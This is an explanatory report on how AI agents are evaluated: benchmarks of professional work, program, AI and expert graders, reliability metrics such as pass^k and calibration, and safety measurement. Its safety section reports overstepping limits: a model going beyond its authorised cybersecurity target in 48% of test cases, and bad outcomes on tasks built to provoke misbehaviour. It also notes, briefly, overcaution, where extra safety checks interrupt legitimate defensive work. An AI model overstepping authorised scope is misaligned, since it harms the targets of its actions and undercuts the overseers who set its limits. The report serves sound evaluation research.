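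Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until the work improved. More time and software alone did little, though. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the organisers had improved both, Brand and Burnham report.

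The index excludes projects that need contact with the client, such as tutoring, and projects whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Graders must be able to see or hear the result, so multimedia work is over-represented. Success doesn't fall on projects that take humans longer, so time horizons are a poor summary of this kind of work.

### Professional work that a program can grade

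In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic projects without human graders. More than 250 experts contributed work they had already completed, much of which had taken days or weeks. Reviewers and engineers turned it into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The agent works on a virtual computer with professional software, and a script compares its output with a hidden reference. Usually the output must meet a basic condition to score at all. For example, a cutting path for a milling machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however precise the rest of the path is.

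The best agent in the June 2026 paper passed 24.0% of the public tasks. In November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first, at 45.9% of 122 tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* later put GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% on the same version. These figures exaggerate the progress since June because the tasks changed, and GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the first version but 42.6% of the second.

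Like GDPval, the benchmark covers only work that people can do on a computer. Each task must also produce a result that a script can check, so the benchmark can include little work in which the main difficulty is deciding what to make.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, describes 108 computer tasks, the median of which takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim expenses through an old company website. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The lab runs its own copies of 31 web services, so every agent starts from the same state and the lab can send messages while the agent works.

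Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in the original paper, and Snorkel AI's November list has Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%. The tasks are less authentic than the freelance projects because a small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after studying tutorials, online discussions and the software itself. The benchmark also replaces the user with a program limited to a fixed set of facts.

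| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Grader | Best score given above | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts write tasks based on their jobs | Blinded experts | 74% wins or ties (February 2026) | Working out what the task requires |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | Experts | 41.3% accepted (November 2026) | Contact with clients |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Experts' completed projects | Mostly programs | 47.5% fully passed | Work with no checkable answer |
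| OSWorld 2.0 | Mostly trained annotators | Mostly programs | 44.3% fully completed | Real users and live websites |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable. A tie with a professional on a seven-hour report and a correct expense claim are different achievements.

### Partial credit

A long task can go wrong in many places, so a grader that gives only a pass or a fail loses information. OSWorld 2.0 checks about 27 points per task. It reports both the share of tasks that pass every check and a partial score, which is the average share of points earned. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so it must have earned an average of about 43% of the points on the tasks it did not complete.

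Partial scores help developers see where an agent fails, but they can mislead buyers, because an expense claim that is 90% finished may be worth nothing. OpenAI's launch table gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI's leaderboard shows that this is the partial score. The model passed 34.2% of the tasks in full. OpenAI also used partial scores for the other models in that row, so the comparison is fair, but a reader could easily mistake 59.3% for the share of tasks completed. Anthropic's 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the newer OSWorld 2.1 is also a partial score, and it excludes the tasks that need internet access.

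### Programs as graders

A grading program gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it checks only what its author thought of. In XLANG Lab's example, the task is to find the shortest walking route, and a program that checks only the places along the way also accepts a driving route.

Software has the best-developed automatic tests, but even these miss much of what matters. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an agent repairs faults in open-source programs and automatic tests check whether each repair works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written repairs from three of the projects. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of these repairs broke other code or fell short of the project's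 quality standards.

Human reviewers are inconsistent too, so METR included 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after a review. The share may be lower for current models, but the study shows that a repair can pass the tests without being good enough to use.

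An answer key can also be wrong. Reviewers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent can fail such a task by following the airline's policy, or pass it by breaking the policy. When almost half the tasks have errors, a gap of several points between two agents may come more from the answer key than from a difference in ability.

Zhu and colleagues, who tried their do-nothing agent on these airline tasks, created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such problems. It covers a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. Its items include whether each task has been shown to be solvable, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether the grader rejects wrong solutions. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found faults in the tasks of seven and in the grading of seven. On CVE-Bench, which tests agents on attacking software, using the checklist reduced the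 overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

For OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab has two people complete each task from start to finish and then has several strong agents attempt it, which reveals shortcuts and valid solutions that the task's author missed. The lab looks for correct work that the grading program would reject and bad work that it would accept. Repairing a benchmark can raise scores without any change in the models, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, warns against mistaking such corrections for progress.

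### AI models as graders

An AI model can grade work that has no single correct form. Evaluators usually give it a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. *APEX-Agents* (2026) presents 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In one, the agent must determine whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The best agent had reached 30% by February 2026. An AI model checks each answer against a list of facts, which Brand and Burnham find reasonable because the facts are fairly objective. Grading with a rubric still gives no credit for a good point that the rubric's author did not foresee, and it can miss a serious error that the rubric doesn't list.

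OpenAI also trained an AI grader to imitate GDPval's experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader is much cheaper and faster than the experts, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for them. They measured the agreement on models from 2025, and an AI grader may become less accurate as the models it grades improve.

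The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened the AI's deliverable and the human's in the relevant programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted around 3% of the work from four earlier agents, about the same share as people did, and then used it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
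|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted everything that people accepted, human graders would have failed about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 work it passed. One project shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and made an attractive picture with an image generator. To notice that the model is crude, a grader has to open it in 3D software and inspect it, and current agents are still weak at operating such software.

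The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it is useful for comparing versions of a model during development, but not for measuring what share of the work a client would accept.

Zeinali and colleagues checked their AI judge against people on 32 of GLM 5.2's deliverables, and the two agreed on 23. The sample is so small that, by a standard calculation, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

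Evaluators can limit errors from AI graders by giving them less to decide. Sun and colleagues reject any task whose only proposed grader is a model asked whether the result looks right. If a video or a rendered scene needs an AI grader, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about it, and a program adds up the answers. XLANG Lab tests each of its AI graders on examples of correct and nearly correct work, and these graders account for only 11.5% of the total score.

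### Experts as graders

Blinded experts can judge qualities that programs and rubrics leave out, such as whether a report is clear enough to send to a client. But 71% agreement means that two qualified people often disagree about the same pair of deliverables. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses on GDPval, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings. A single verdict on one deliverable is therefore weak evidence, though averaging over hundreds of comparisons smooths out much of the disagreement.

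Blinding is also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. An expert who recognised these signs could unintentionally score AI work higher or lower. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about whether graders judge work as a paying customer would or go by its appearance.

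High agreement among graders can be misleading. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index, far above GDPval's 71%. But when the index launched, even the best agent failed 97.5% of the projects. Graders who rejected everything would have agreed every time, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they agree on work that is nearly good enough. This limitation matters more now that agents pass 20% to 40% of the projects.

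Work is hardest to grade when its value depends on judgement about what will turn out to be useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI models choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, with two scoring near chance and one below it. The human figure also limits what any such test can show. If people match the labels only 77% of the time, the labels are partly a matter of opinion, and a model that disagrees with one of them may be right.

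### Realism against control

Each of these benchmarks gives up some realism to make its results repeatable and its grades dependable. Sun and colleagues show this trade-off most clearly in their advice to contributors. They would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no program can check the result, but would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the map, characters and events with the original. The accepted task tests whether an agent can use game-making software, but it removes the design work, which is what a client would usually be paying for.

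Access to the live web raises the same problem. GDPval lets models search it, as an employee would, but pages disappear and later events give away answers. XLANG Lab's copies of websites stay the same for every agent, but they leave out the unexpected login checks and redesigned pages found on the live web. The mess of real work is also hard to reproduce. APEX-Agents includes duplicate files and unfinished projects in its folders, which is closer to an office than GDPval's tidy attachments, but Brand and Burnham are unsure how closely this invented mess resembles a real one.

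How realistic a task should be depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A live trial with real clients would be the most realistic test, but two agents would face different clients, and luck could decide which did better. Comparing agents fairly therefore justifies some loss of realism in exchange for a controlled task. An employer deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs to see it handle vague requests, missing files and people who change their minds, over repeated runs that show whether it copes every time.

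The online shop from the earlier example can get much of both. It can replay past refund requests, with the customers' details changed, in a copy of its order system, where a program checks who received how much. Staff can grade a sample of the replies without knowing whether a colleague or the agent wrote them. An AI grader can mark the rest, provided the shop compares its grades with the staff's and repeats the comparison whenever the agent's model changes. But the replay can only use the messages that the customer originally sent to a human, so if the agent replies differently, the customer's next message may no longer make sense.

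## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

A shop that wants an agent to pay refunds unsupervised needs to know more than the agent's average success rate. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of requests correctly. One fails only on orders that include a gift card, and fails on all of them, so the shop can send those orders to staff. The other fails at random, so the shop can't tell in advance which requests to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues from cases like these that evaluators should measure reliability separately from success.

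### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Running each task several times shows the difference between the two agents. Alongside pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, evaluators report pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

The agent that fails at random has a *p* of 0.9 on every request. In eight attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once but has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The agent that fails only on gift cards scores 90% on both measures, because it either always succeeds or always fails on a given request.

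Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep the best, as when searching for a mathematical proof. Pass^k is more useful for an agent that acts unattended, because a refund sent to the wrong person causes harm even if the next attempt would have been right.

In practice, evaluators estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimates are

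$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs on a task, for example, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 60%. Evaluators calculate pass^*k* for each task and then average over tasks. Raising the overall success rate to the power *k* underestimates pass^*k* when some tasks are harder than others.

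A model's accuracy on a single attempt can greatly overstate its reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group of similar ones correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models averaged 85.8%, while one weaker model managed only 18.6%. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, the average for the five best would be only about 61%, so their failures must cluster on particular questions.

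The models answered single questions without tools, so the results don't show how they would do as agents. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, which makes failures more common than on ordinary easy questions. People answered 90.8% of a sample correctly, a lower share than the best models did on a single attempt.

Repeated runs can also separate agents that look alike on their best attempts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models five times each on jobs that required a series of requests to simulated web services. The models differed by 7 percentage points in the share of jobs they completed at least once, but by 44 points in the share they completed every time.

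The formula *p*^k is also used to predict success on long tasks, but its predictions can be too low. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the formula predicts that it will complete 20 steps 36% of the time. Wan and colleagues tested this kind of prediction and found that success on 20-part jobs was 33 percentage points higher than the success rates on the separate parts implied. Agents may have done better because they didn't need every part. Successful runs typically took about 14 requests, fewer than one per part.

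### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Pass^k doesn't show whether an agent can handle unusual wording or identify when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and found the same four concerns in each, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divide these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. They report safety (how often and how badly an agent breaks rules) separately so that an average can't hide a rare disaster.

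Outcome consistency is the degree to which an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2q_1 - 1)^2 + (2q_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2q_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

Here *T* is the number of tasks and each *q* is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task. A task solved in four of five runs has a *q* of 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. One solved in three of five scores 0.04. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, because the formula measures consistency rather than success.

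Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The researchers corrected the mistake for the final paper after several readers noticed it, so consistency figures from the preprint aren't comparable with the current ones. Using only five runs makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but by a standard calculation it will score 0.2 on average.

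Other consistency measures compare an agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it spends across runs. Two runs can both end in a correct refund while one costs many times as much as the other, which makes it hard for a shop to budget.

Robustness is the share of its normal success rate that an agent keeps when conditions change:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

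Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate. They calculate this ratio for technical faults, for changes in data formats and tool names, and for rephrased instructions. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when customers word their requests differently scores 0.9. An agent that falls from 20% to 18% gets the same score, so robustness means little without the success rate.

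Predictability depends on the agent's confidence, which the researchers obtain by asking it after each task how sure it is of its answer. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its success rate. The calculation sorts tasks into *B* groups by confidence and finds the gap *g* in each group between the average confidence and the share of successes:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \frac{n_1 g_1 + n_2 g_2 + \dots + n_B g_B}{N}$$

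where *n* is the number of tasks in a group and *N* the total. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right. It is the share of all pairs of one success (*y* = 1) and one failure (*y* = 0) in which the success came with higher confidence *c*:

$$P_{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{\#\{(i,j): y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0,\ c_i > c_j\}}{n_{\text{succ}}\, n_{\text{fail}}}$$

Guessing would give about 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by penalising the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

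$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{(c_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (c_T - y_T)^2}{T}$$

An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be of little help. Suppose a refund agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case. It is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to tell which cases to check. Its Brier score, calculated here as one minus the mean squared error so that higher is better, is 0.84. If it reported 95% confidence when right and 30% when wrong, it would score 0.98.

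The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One is GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other is τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, but they used only its 26 airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task, with typos and abbreviations, and made each tool call fail with a probability of 20%.

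Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show the pattern on τ-bench for two OpenAI models released about four months apart.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
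| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded much more often and judged its own work more accurately, but its results were hardly more consistent. With only 26 tasks, a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance.

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 62.8% and an overall reliability of 0.79, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives GPT-5.5's outcome consistency as 0.60, which means two runs of the same task had different outcomes about a quarter of the time. The researchers found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

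Across runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Another possible reason is that weak models fail the same tasks every time, which raises their consistency score.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These agents' confidence scores became better predictors of how often they would fail, but not of which tasks they would fail on.

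Most agents handled technical faults well, and many scored 1.00. They handled rephrasing less well, with scores on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. The researchers find it surprising that agents handle real faults better than a change of wording, but their fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error. With the probabilities in the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that agents could cope with a long outage.

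*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models in two harnesses on 17 engineering simulation tasks. The highest pass^3, the rate of success on all three attempts at a task, was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5. Even the most consistent combination of model and harness would therefore fail at least once in three attempts on about a fifth of the tasks. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and results on other newer models are mixed.

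*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gives more encouraging results for agents that diagnose the causes of faults. It compares a model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, over three runs. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. Sol was better at this work mainly because it was more consistent.

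### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Reliability still needs separate measurement on long professional tasks, since the best agents complete fewer than half of those in Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would not need separate reliability tests, because an agent that always succeeds is consistent and can report full confidence every time without being wrong. But they point out that agents are far from perfect on realistic work, and that evaluators keep writing harder tests as models improve. Their argument is weaker for routine work that agents already do almost without error. Results like Sol's also support the objection that reliability will come with capability and so needs no separate measurement.

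The best evidence for measuring reliability separately from success rate comes from agents with similar success rates but different consistency. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of GAIA tasks and another agent solved 68.5%, but their outcome consistency was 0.60 and 0.84. Two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 25% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 10% of the time for the other agent, a gap too large for the small difference in success rate to explain.

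A more technical objection is that the consistency measure rises automatically as success nears 100%. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs can't score below (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81, no matter how its failures are spread across tasks, and at 99% the minimum is 0.96. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that they designed their measures so that gains in accuracy don't automatically bring gains in reliability. That is roughly true of outcome consistency at moderate success rates, but not near 0% or 100%.

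Three agents on GAIA show the problem. They succeeded 12.9%, 68.5% and 79.2% of the time, and all three scored 0.84 on outcome consistency. The weakest agent had less room to vary, because it nearly always failed. A fairer comparison divides the variation between runs of the same task by all the variation possible at the agent's average success rate *a*:

$$\frac{1 - C_{\text{out}}}{4a(1-a)}$$

By this rough calculation, chance differences between runs account for about 36% of the variation in the weakest agent's results, 19% for the agent that scored 68.5% and 24% for the one that scored 79.2%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly separates variation between runs from differences between tasks.

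The flaw also affects the main finding. Across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 on outcome consistency. A model that starts to solve some tasks it used to fail will often become less consistent at first. Part of the slow growth in reliability may therefore come from the formula, which gave early models credit for failing every time. But the researchers chose their measures before running the experiments, so they are unlikely to have picked them to produce a gap.

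### Useful variation and a narrow base

Some variation is useful. A writing assistant should not produce the same story every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of their framework can drop or reweight measures that don't suit the work. For instance, a refund agent can vary the wording of its messages as long as customers with the same claim get the same decision.

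This flexibility makes the overall score less useful for comparing agents. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, points out that equal weights won't suit every use and that the researchers give little guidance on choosing others. It also suggests that some measures may rise and fall together, so the average could count the same property twice. The separate scores are more informative for a buyer than the total.

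The researchers also acknowledge that two benchmarks are weak evidence for a claim about agents in general. They used one harness per benchmark, and another could give quite different results. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark of scientific programming, Princeton University found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the harness the researchers had been using. The reliability study hasn't yet covered Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, though the researchers plan to test both. They also turned off random word sampling where a model allowed it, which probably made the agents more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

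Agents tested under these conditions were often inconsistent, and their success rates alone did not show how inconsistent they were. Whether reliability lags behind capability in general remains uncertain, because the answer depends on the measure and the kind of work.

### How reliable an unattended agent has to be

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone can catch its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, from automation, in which nobody does. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers could reject bad suggestions. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without review.

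Air Canada's chatbot shows what can happen when a chatbot's answers aren't reviewed. It told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer.

For the refund agent, three possible arrangements call for different evidence.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a wrong payment | Most important evidence |
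|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts refunds and staff approve them | Staff | Success rate and time spent checking |
| The agent pays when it is confident and passes other requests to staff | Staff, but only for requests the agent passes on | Discrimination, and the error rate among payments the agent makes alone |
| The agent pays every refund | Nobody | Pass^k, robustness to rephrasing, and a very low error rate |

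The second arrangement is an attractive compromise, but it depends on agents identifying the requests they are likely to get wrong. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence was no better than chance at predicting which tasks they had got right. A shop should therefore test whether an agent's confidence distinguishes successes from failures on the shop's own requests before letting the agent decide which ones to pass on.

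Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work unattended would need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. This range is their judgement, not a measured threshold. Even an 80% time horizon, which is stricter than the usual 50%, allows one failure in five. At 10,000 requests a month, a 90% success rate means 1,000 failures a month, 99.9% means ten, and 99.999% means about one every ten months.

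The researchers doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach such rates. If the recent trend continued linearly, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. But they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, so progress on their scale would slow. Both forecasts are based on little data.

Rates this high are also hard to demonstrate. It takes about 3,000 cases without a failure to support a success rate of 99.9%, and about 300,000 to support 99.999%. Few shops could run that many test cases, so a shop that wants full automation would have to start with small refunds that staff check afterwards and raise the refund limit as evidence builds up.

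Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to make repeated runs a basic requirement. It also asked that evaluation reports state whether an agent will work under human review or alone.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence that matches both. They count recognising that a conclusion can't be supported and passing the case to a person as reliable behaviour. A simple pass^k would record that as a failure, so the shop has to decide in advance which transfers to staff are correct. Pan and colleagues also warn that a change to the model, instructions or tools may invalidate the evidence, so the shop would have to repeat the affected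 tests before letting the updated agent pay refunds alone.

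## Measuring safety in realistic tasks

A refund agent could consistently pay the wrong person, so evaluators need to measure harm as well as consistency. They use "safety" for several properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Meaning of safety | How evaluators test it | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Ask the model for something harmful, often in disguise | Share of requests it refuses |
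| Avoiding damage during legitimate work | Give an agent an ordinary task with rules it could break, and inspect its actions | How often it breaks a rule, and how badly |
| Not adding to what malicious users can do | Compare people with and without the model on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task | Uplift, or how much more people achieve with the model |

GPT-6 Astra shows why these need separate tests, because it is safer as an assistant than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but would be more dangerous in the hands of an attacker. OpenAI found Astra far less likely than Sol to go beyond its instructions. Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, with suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely on its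 own.

### Refusal rates and real exposure

A refusal rate counts every kind of harmful request equally, although some are far more common than others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose weighting each category by how often it comes up in real use:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

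Their example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and request shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below shows the formula's results for their figures.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
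| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The paper's published figures are about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. Neither follows from its formula, and the two may have been swapped. Correcting them doesn't change the main point, which is that refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by 13 percentage points, but estimated exposure differs about 800-fold.

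Frequency alone is a poor guide to risk. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, so a score weighted only by frequency would almost ignore such requests. A model can also earn a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's extra checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, so a refusal test should include legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

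Weighting by use can also mislead people comparing models. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental health scenarios involving US teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The estimated "potential-harm burden" was still about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT accounted for 59% of use and Claude for 3%. Dividing each burden by the estimated number of conversations gives 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, which reverses the order. A parent choosing a chatbot would need this figure per conversation, though the total could help a regulator decide where to look first.

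### Damage during legitimate work

OpenAI tested whether agents stay within their authority by giving models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and recording whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI built the test after a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the lesson was that developers need more than an isolated test environment to keep a very capable model contained.

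OpenAI also has a benchmark of computer tasks that it selected to provoke misbehaviour. The rate of bad outcomes was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tasks are deliberately hard. They are more useful for comparing models, but OpenAI wrote the test and could tune its own model to do well on it. If it chose tasks that Sol had already failed, the results would also exaggerate Astra's improvement over Sol.

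Those figures are for the models without Auto-Review, a check in OpenAI's products that can block an agent's action. With Auto-Review on, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. Sol's rate was about nine times Astra's without the check and 2.4 times with it. A customer who uses the product with Auto-Review on should therefore expect a smaller difference between the models than the earlier figures suggest.

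The surrounding system can also create harm that no single part would cause. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. A test of the language model alone would miss this. The paper does not estimate how common such chains are.

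Harm can also build up over time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that evaluators should judge whole interactions, because a user can spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking messages. An agent with a memory can also store a false statement and later treat it as fact. A customer might tell the refund agent in one conversation that staff have waived the return deadline, then claim the refund in another. Testing each conversation separately would not show whether the agent had stored the claim as fact.

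### Weighting violations by severity

Once evaluators have a record of what an agent did, they have to turn it into a measure. Rabanser and colleagues use a formula from classical risk analysis:

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

*P* is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks at least one rule, and *E* is the average severity of those violations. An AI model reads the record of each task and rates violations as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts.

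Agents with very different failures can get the same score. Suppose agent A commits low-severity violations in 40% of tasks and agent B commits high-severity ones in 10%:

$$R_A = 1 - 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.9, \qquad R_B = 1 - 0.10 \times 1 = 0.9$$

At 10,000 refund requests a month, A would commit 4,000 minor violations, such as omitting a processing time, and B would commit 1,000 serious ones, such as paying a stranger. Their scores match only because the scale counts one serious violation as equal to four minor ones. If the shop considered a serious violation 100 times as bad as a minor one, A would score 0.996 and B would still score 0.9.

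Violations with the top score can also differ in severity. Sending one customer's £90 refund to the wrong account and exposing the whole customer database could both count as 1. The number of violations at each level, with a description of the worst, is therefore more useful to a shop than the combined score.

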